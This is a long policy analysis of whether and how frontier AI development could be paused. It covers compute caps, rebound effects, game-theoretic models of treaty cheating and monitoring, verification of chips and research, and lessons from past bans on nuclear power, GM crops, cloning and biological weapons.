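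elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer a compute cap to a waiting period but would combine them if politics allowed. A cap slows research at once, whereas a waiting period does more later, when AI does more of the research. The AI Futures Project points out a political advantage of waiting periods: people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have little reason to object, because on their view the rule would cost little.

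### Whether AI researchers could replace scarce compute

The main objection to the Whitfill model is that it leaves out AI systems that do research. It assumes that compute is the bottleneck in research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such process begins.

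In their version with research staff, methods would improve about 4.3-fold a year, faster than the current 3.5-fold, if AI multiplied research labour tenfold every year while compute for experiments and training stayed fixed. But under a freeze on all compute, chips running AIs that do research would be unavailable for experiments, so the number of these AIs could grow quickly only if each needed much less compute.

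*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 GovAI paper by Karthik Tadepalli, examines when AI progress would keep accelerating with compute and human staff both fixed. Tadepalli found that AI must both take over more research tasks and run more efficiently on the tasks it already does, and that rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Recent data suggest that AI is taking over tasks fast enough, but that efficiency gains are borderline. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of his simulations, so the odds are roughly even that a compute freeze would hold progress back for long, at least if companies could still use AI in research.

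There is evidence that AI already speeds up research. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to three times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and his colleagues brought their forecasts of an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers forward to 2027. But outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

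METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot experiment, gives more direct evidence. It randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task is relevant because a faster script gets more out of the same chips. However, the pilot covered only one task and measured savings in people's time, not compute.

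None of this happened under a freeze on compute. Anthropic's acceleration came while the industry's compute was growing quickly, so its AI may have helped researchers use new chips rather than do without them. Chinese developers have had trouble buying chips for years, so they are a better test of whether ingenuity can replace compute.

### Chip controls on Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but this has not halted Chinese progress. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

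The capability gap between the United States and China is smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Under the Whitfill model, if compute grows fivefold a year, a country with a ninth of the compute would be about 16 months behind. That comparison is crude because several American companies split the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. Chinese developers have also become good at saving compute. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export rules.

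But the AI Futures Project thinks much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A restriction that also stopped the leaders would remove that help, so the Chinese experience probably understates how much a worldwide compute limit would slow progress. It's also hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused, since Chinese developers might have been behind anyway.

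The controls also had a large loophole, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Their progress is therefore weak evidence about how developers would cope with a complete freeze on compute.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing its research. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

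Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week delay and found that it would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher, but he attributes the small effect to Anthropic continuing its research. Its staff could go on testing ideas, and the model they start training in January can include whatever they learn in the meantime. The delay may have very little effect on when human-level AI arrives, even if it matters a good deal to Anthropic's position against OpenAI.

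The length of a restriction can be a poor measure of how much it slows capability. For example, a law that delayed every large training run by six weeks might set the whole industry back by less than a week.

### The rebound after a pause

A longer pause can also lose much of its effect once it ends. Chips and ideas may keep accumulating during the pause, and developers can then use them all at once. OpenAI raised this concern in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), arguing that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the final stage slower because less unused compute would have built up.

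If a pause stopped all training and capability research for two years while the stock of chips kept growing fivefold a year, developers would end the pause with 25 times as many chips but would have missed a 12-fold improvement in methods. Under the Whitfill model with β at 1, their first new systems would be about ten months behind the old trend, not two years. The extra chips would let them run more experiments and quickly find most of the missing methods, so a year later they would be a little over a month behind.

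That is close to the largest rebound one could expect. It assumes that companies can use every chip from the first day and that 25 times as many chips can run useful experiments 25 times as fast. Researchers would still need time to think of experiments and learn from the results. If their time is the main bottleneck, the delay would stay much closer to two years.

The size of the rebound also depends on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause. Investors who expected a ban to last would have less reason to fund new data centres, although they might keep funding them if companies could still sell access to existing models. A pause that lets developers go on serving customers does less economic damage and is easier to keep in place, but the revenue from those customers also helps pay for the chips that would make a rebound possible.

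The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder". It considers this a serious danger under an international agreement, which could last for years or decades and then collapse, and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. It worries less about a pause in the United States alone, which it expects to last about a year at most before China catches up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, rejects stopping and restarting more broadly. He thinks halting progress only to resume it from a worse position would be a "blunder", and would rather have governments adjust the speed of development as they go.

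## Whether a halt would hold across borders

If only the United States stopped frontier development, the world's best AI would stop improving until a developer in another country caught up. A national ban can therefore cause a halt only if other countries also stop or can't continue without the country that imposed it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well, they expected the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. China was roughly six months behind, but catching up with a leader that has stopped may take longer than that, because the follower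 gradually runs out of things to copy.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches a leader that has stopped after this many months:

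T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the gap in capability when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part mostly through its own research.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. Both estimates can be true only if the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. The 81% comes from two forecasters' judgments rather than from measurement, and it changes a good deal with them. In the simple formula, a four-month lead implies 94% and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

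Once the follower has caught up, it has nobody left to copy, and in Gan's model its own research then runs at about 13% of the speed the leader would have managed from the same point. If the United States stopped, the world frontier would therefore stop advancing for about a year and then resume at that slower speed. A year is too short to count as a halt, although the slowdown after it would be severe.

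The follower in Gan's model is probably too weak to represent China. It does its own research only as fast as a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute could, whereas Parrack estimates that America has nine times as much compute as China, which puts China at about 11%. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so with 11% China would work at about a third of American speed. It would then catch up in about 11 months without copying anything, and sooner if it copied American research.

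In the model, a leader keeps its place as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. On these figures, the United States could unilaterally slow to about a third of full speed, but it would lose its lead if it stopped for a year. Tighter controls would help only a little. Gan finds that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion would lengthen it to 14.9.

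### Why a joint pause has a time limit

If both countries pause, the gap between their best systems stays the same. But the stock of chips keeps growing, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating two years into the pause has far more compute than one that starts on the first day, so it needs less time to catch up in secret, and its rival has less time to notice and respond.

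Gan then asks when two governments would still keep such an agreement. In the model, each government gets a payoff of 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is another prisoner's dilemma, and both race. Monitoring helps because a government that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. Both are then racing openly, and the government that cheated gets only 1.0.

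If w is the number of months available to catch a cheat, deterrence requires monitoring of at least

m = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w ≈ 0.383/w

where m is the rate per month at which inspectors would uncover a secret programme. Each government gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

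| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Would both governments pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

In the model, cooperation lasts until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a government that cheated could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the governments never reach an agreement. A one-month delay in responding to cheating shortens cooperation from 18.9 months to 14.8, and if compute doubles every three months instead of six, it falls to 10.9. The two governments could extend cooperation to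 25.5 months by also agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research and checking that both did.

The 18.9-month figure depends on illustrative payoffs and an illustrative monitoring cost, so it is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs. The more reliable result is that a joint pause becomes harder to keep while compute grows. If the governments also stopped compute growth, the catch-up time would stay the same.

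Some of Gan's assumptions make agreement look too hard. Gan assumes that the cheating country uses its whole research programme, which would be difficult to hide from inspectors. Gan also counts any loss of the lead as a strategic defeat, even though in the same model a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the start would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. But Gan also makes agreement look too easy by leaving the military and commercial secrets that inspections might reveal out of the monitoring cost, and by giving the follower much less compute than the leader. If the follower had equal compute and still started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for any agreement at Gan's baseline cost.

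### A treaty that would stop below human level

Scher and colleagues drafted the full text of a treaty that could last for decades. The United States and China would lead it and bring in as many other countries as possible. It would stop development before anyone built AI that could automate AI research, so it would prevent human-level AI as well as superintelligence.

The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. People could keep using existing models. The limits are very low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times the upper limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, known for its low cost, took about four times that limit.

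To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and put any group of more than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At typical efficiency they would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so an owner who hid a cluster of that size could not quickly train a prohibited model.

A rule based only on compute would gradually stop working as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match today's 10<sup>24</sup>-FLOP model with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, an amount that needs no approval. Their draft agreement therefore also prohibits research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect, such as work on training a model across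 many scattered computers. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they propose building towards it in stages, starting with transparency measures. Their 2025 draft may also be out of date. They warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of those more intrusive controls.

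### Plan A stops after human-level AI

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race that would have led to superintelligence in 2030. They let AI advance under a shared limit, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" (Axios' *First look*, 2026).

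In the Plan A scenario, AI reaches human level by 2035, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Plan A would therefore halt progress beyond human-level AI but only slow progress towards it. The project also presents a stricter Plan S, intended to delay superintelligence by more than 25 years, as possibly the better plan.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, says that under the deal the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them into data centres that each side could audit. The project expects them to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

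A project confined to hidden chips would be much weaker than the cheat in Gan's model. Under Gan's rule for compute, 1.5% of a country's chips would support research at about an eighth of its usual speed, which lengthens the catch-up time in the simple formula from 12 months to about 26. But Plan A also calls for developers to publish their research and for other countries to reach the frontier, which would remove the lead that gives a government time to respond. If a six-month head start between equals were decisive, the governments in Gan's model could not sustain an agreement. If only a 12-month head start were decisive, they could sustain an agreement for 12.4 months, compared with the 60 months that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

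Plan A's remedy is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses, so that a new race would start with roughly the old amount of compute. This would address the cause of Gan's time limit, but governments would have to be willing to destroy some of the most valuable property in their countries during a crisis. *Additional research for Plan A*, a later post, suggests a simpler alternative that would restrain capability mainly by limiting compute, which its author thinks would also be easier to enforce.

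The authors put the probability of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. A columnist at Semafor thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale", because it needs leaders to set aside politics and personal interest. China's motive for agreeing is perhaps more believable. Alexander points out that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

### What inspectors could count and what they would miss

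Inspectors would have to check that known chips were doing only permitted work and that nobody was hiding other chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published at Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special monitoring hardware, and Kokotajlo's team expects the first devices to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

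Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates the power and compute of the largest sites from satellite images and building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and found inconsistencies, so inspectors would need to check declarations against their own evidence. Kokotajlo's team thinks that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

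Research is much harder to observe. Researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, according to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want to test its ideas on more chips. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the code for every large training run, which would keep secret discoveries off monitored chips.

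Scher lists 28 possible measures. Governments could reward whistleblowers; the American financial regulator, for example, has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could station inspectors permanently inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. They could interview researchers, search buildings at short notice, and use AI to screen code for prohibited work. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so there are fairly few to watch. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

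The hardest problem in enforcing a halt is a secret data centre run by a government with good security. Its main weakness is its staff, any of whom might reveal it. But the more research AI does, the fewer people the project needs, and once AI can do all of it, the project needs only the chips. Research would therefore be easiest to police while AI is still well below human level, which is when governments have the least reason to agree to a ban.

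### What governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi have not agreed to limit AI development. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel might stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but developers could carry on as before.

They met again at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would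 work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if fully enforced, such a rule would not limit which AI systems either country could train.

Xi's position sounds closer to a joint pause than Trump's, but China has not offered to stop training its own models or to admit foreign inspectors. Trump has shown some interest in verification. In his speech to the United Nations in September 2025, he proposed an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. This would use AI to check compliance with an existing treaty, but it would not place AI itself under a treaty.

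Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
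- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would set a limit on capability or compute. The G20 works by consensus and can't bind its members, so American opposition to global rules could weaken even this text. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so slow negotiations could delay domestic rules too. The compact could still help prepare for a later pause, because independent experts with access to developers would gain experience that inspectors would need. But nothing governments had agreed by early December contradicts Amodei's view that a full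 pause is the least likely of the possible deals with China.

### Whether enforcement would need intolerable surveillance

Enforcing a ban on research would affect individuals, whereas inspecting a few hundred large data centres would mostly affect the companies that own them. Scher's list of ways to enforce a research ban includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, polygraph tests, sting operations, and automated screening of what users ask AI models and what the models answer. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

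A long halt might eventually require stricter controls, because if methods kept improving, ordinary home computers could one day run dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor all these computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they propose restricting research instead. Alexander writes that completely stopping the advance of chips and methods could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions", and prefers a plan that achieves its aims within a decade or two.

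Supporters of a halt answer that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and keep some nuclear research secret. Engineers may also be able to limit how intrusive inspections are. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The equipment would disclose only information agreed in advance, and confidential data would never leave the building.

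The argument about concentrated power will persuade only people who think superintelligence is possible fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that will see a definite loss of privacy in return for protection from something that may never happen. The privacy equipment is a stronger answer, but it protects only the users of known data centres, not a researcher whom the police suspect of working on a banned idea at home.

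Even people who favour strong restrictions disagree about how far to control ideas. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to make it a serious crime to share advanced AI knowledge with anyone who lacked a security clearance. The project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to harsher rules if political support appeared. Another participant pointed out that secrecy could undermine the treaty, because if American and Chinese officials both knew a very efficient method that the public didn't, each government could use it without the other finding out.

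How much surveillance a halt would need depends largely on its length. Governments could probably enforce a pause of two or three years mainly by watching large data centres, because better methods would not yet have made small clusters dangerous. To keep AI below human level for decades, they would have to police research or watch ever smaller computers, and either would be much harder for a democracy to accept.

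## What past bans and moratoria did to other technologies

Governments have often kept a valuable technology out of their own countries, sometimes for decades, but they have rarely stopped one worldwide. The table compares eight of the best-known attempts.

| Case | Research or only use? | National or global? | Substitutes | Profit or military gain forgone | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
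| Nuclear power, since the 1970s | Use | National | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | Large | Belgium reversed its ban in 2025 and Italy in 2026 |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe, since 1998 | Use, though research also shrank | Regional | Ordinary crops, imported GM feed | Moderate | Approvals resumed in 2004 under strict rules |
| Human cloning, since 1997 | Mostly use | National laws in many countries | Other fertility treatment | Small in the short run | Still in force |
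| Heritable gene editing, since the 1990s | Mostly use | National laws in many countries | Embryo screening | Small so far | Still in force, with one known breach |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Research | Global but voluntary | Few | Large but years away | Safety guidelines replaced it |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Research, through funding | National (US) | Safer experiments | Small | Case-by-case review replaced it |
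| Supersonic flight over US land, since 1973 | Use | National | Ordinary jets | Uncertain | President ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| Biological weapons, since 1975 | Development and possession | Global treaty | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Disputed | Still in force, after a huge Soviet violation |

### Nuclear power and the cost of regulation

The United States never banned nuclear power, but its reactors became so expensive that utilities stopped ordering them. If regulation was responsible, this is the best example of a government stopping a technology without banning it. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s, the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months. Costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt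 for plants finished after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Researchers disagree about how much of that rise regulation caused. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compiled costs for 349 reactors. American reactors that were half-built when the accident happened had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus blames hundreds of new safety requirements, many of which applied to plants already under construction, and also cites a 1971 court ruling that subjected reactor licences to environmental law. Licensing stopped for two years, and reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more.

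Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) that these figures leave out interest during construction and that the team had chosen its data selectively. But leaving out interest probably understates what regulation cost in America, because a plant that takes twice as long to build accrues more interest.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. According to a government database from the time, fast-changing safety rules caused much of this, along with rework and low morale. For the airtight containment building around the reactor, the paper attributed about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff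 and inspectors interfering with construction. Other causes included workers waiting for tools and materials, and a new design that needed much thicker steel. The 30% is probably a low estimate of regulation's share, because safety was part of the reason for the new design. However, the building accounts for only 3–4% of a plant's cost.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, attributes a tenfold increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety oversight, which goes beyond the evidence. Regulation may well have doubled the cost of the plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but poor management also raised costs, and utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s because demand for electricity had slowed.

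Other countries kept building. By Pielke's figures, South Korea's costs fell by about 40% between its first reactor and its most recent ones, and China's fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt to $1,300. Both countries gained experience at home, South Korea by repeating a standard design and China by replacing imported parts with its own. Even so, GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, counts 415 reactors in operation worldwide, about as many as in 1990. In 2025 three new ones opened and seven closed. Many separate national decisions thus nearly stopped the number of reactors worldwide from growing, without any treaty.

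Several outright bans on nuclear power are now ending. Italians rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports that the Senate voted 81–51 in September to create a legal framework for new reactors, though it has not authorised any. The government cited rising demand for electricity, partly from data centres, and insecure energy supplies since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Belgium's parliament voted 102–8 in May 2025 to drop its phase-out (S&P Global, 2025, *Belgian parliament approves new nuclear capacity, life extensions*). Denmark is reconsidering its 40-year-old ban (World Nuclear News, *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*). These bans were easy to keep while imported gas was cheap, but became much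 less popular when its price rose.

### GM crops and supersonic airliners

From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops for more than five years. A group of member governments blocked approvals, although no law imposed a moratorium, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. Since 2015 national governments have been able to opt out of growing GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half of them have done so. Farmers worldwide now grow GM crops on roughly 200 million hectares, but farmers in the EU grow only one type of GM maize, mostly in Spain.

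European research on GM crops shrank along with their use. The European Commission's research centre found in 2003 that applications for field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina. But the technology kept advancing because farmers in the Americas kept buying the seeds. Europe also avoided much of the cost of its policy by importing GM soya for animal feed.

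A Federal Aviation Administration rule that took effect in April 1973 banned civilian supersonic flight over land in the United States because of the noise from sonic booms. The ban covered only one country, but it closed the world's most valuable market for fast domestic flights. The British-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly across the Atlantic, and only 14 of the aircraft entered commercial service.

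It's hard to say how much of this failure the ban caused. Congress had cut off money for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes a few months before the ban began in 1973. Concorde also burned a lot of fuel, which became much more expensive later that year. In June 2025, 52 years after the ban took effect, President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it. By then the start-up Boom Supersonic had flown a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, which weakened part of the original reason for the ban.

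### Pauses on research

In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee had no power to enforce the request, but scientists complied. The pause ended after about seven months, when researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years. The company Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, so the pause can't have delayed the technology by much.

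The other research pause lasted longer but covered less. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, about half of which officials later exempted. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. Foreign and privately funded laboratories could continue throughout. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

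These two cases most closely resemble a ban on AI research, and neither is evidence that such a ban could last. Scientists accepted the 1974 pause partly because they expected to resume soon and belonged to a small, close community in which everyone knew who was doing what. AI research involves many more people and much more money.

### Human cloning and gene editing

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002, WIRED magazine regularly presented human cloning as the future, something readers should get used to. Many countries then prohibited the cloning of people, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration against it. The United States never passed a federal ban. Nearly 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned human has been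 born.

The bans on human cloning mostly affected births, and related research continued. American researchers made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. Cloning is also inefficient and dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents or doctors would accept such odds for a child, so the bans prevented something that hardly anyone urgently wanted.

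A European convention of 1997 prohibited heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that a child will pass on. Since 2015, Congress has stopped the US drug regulator from considering applications to try it, through a clause it renews with the annual budget. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The only confirmed edited birth since then is a third child from the same project. The ban on gene editing held despite this breach, but a single developer who broke a ban on frontier AI could build a system and copy it around the world.

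### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no body to inspect for compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted the violation in 1992.

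The United States kept to the ban, but it had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, when it judged that its nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. The treaty therefore did least to restrain the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons most. The Soviet example also weakens the hope that insiders would quickly expose a secret AI project, since no insider decisively exposed the Soviet weapons programme for about 15 years. But a large data centre would be easier to spot from outside than a pharmaceutical plant that secretly made weapons.

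### What made a ban hold

Bans lasted when people could do without the technology. Italians could burn gas and passengers could take ordinary jets. Cloning would have taken a generation or more to give anyone a commercial advantage. The most successful worldwide ban on a profitable technology, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, also fits this pattern. Governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The treaty gave developing countries longer to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. By 2010, production had almost stopped everywhere.

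*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a collection of cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for an outbreak to reach them. AI Impacts estimates that the failure to use such trials early in the COVID-19 pandemic led to the loss of $1–10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. Korzekwa more modestly suggests that the trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics committees held companies back even though, by either account, the gain would have been large and immediate.

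Korzekwa suggests two reasons. The first is that a regulator takes the blame if an approved trial harms someone but gets little credit if it succeeds. The second is that a vaccine company could not have kept most of the benefit. Korzekwa considers the second the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation. AI developers expect to keep far more of the gain, since they can sell access to a better model as soon as it is ready.

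Bans tend to last longer than the people who introduced them planned. The post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* explains that when a ban is due to expire, the coalition behind it usually remains in place, while the industry has less money for lobbying. Investors and students have also moved to other fields. The American rule on supersonic flight and the annual clause on gene editing both lasted a long time this way, but the recombinant-DNA pause ended quickly because its supporters were the researchers themselves.

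The same post is evidence against a fast rebound after an AI pause. It reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that caught up after an outside event interrupted it. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose rapidly once drivers could get jet engines. But the Second World War caused that interruption, and aircraft engines kept improving during it. A long AI ban, by contrast, would probably also slow progress in chips, because AI developers buy a large share of the world's advanced chips.

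### Whether the cases apply to AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, uses cases like these to argue that holding back a technology is common. She lists medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetic modification and geoengineering among the valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed. She notes that the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also thinks the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to it. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of penicillin in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

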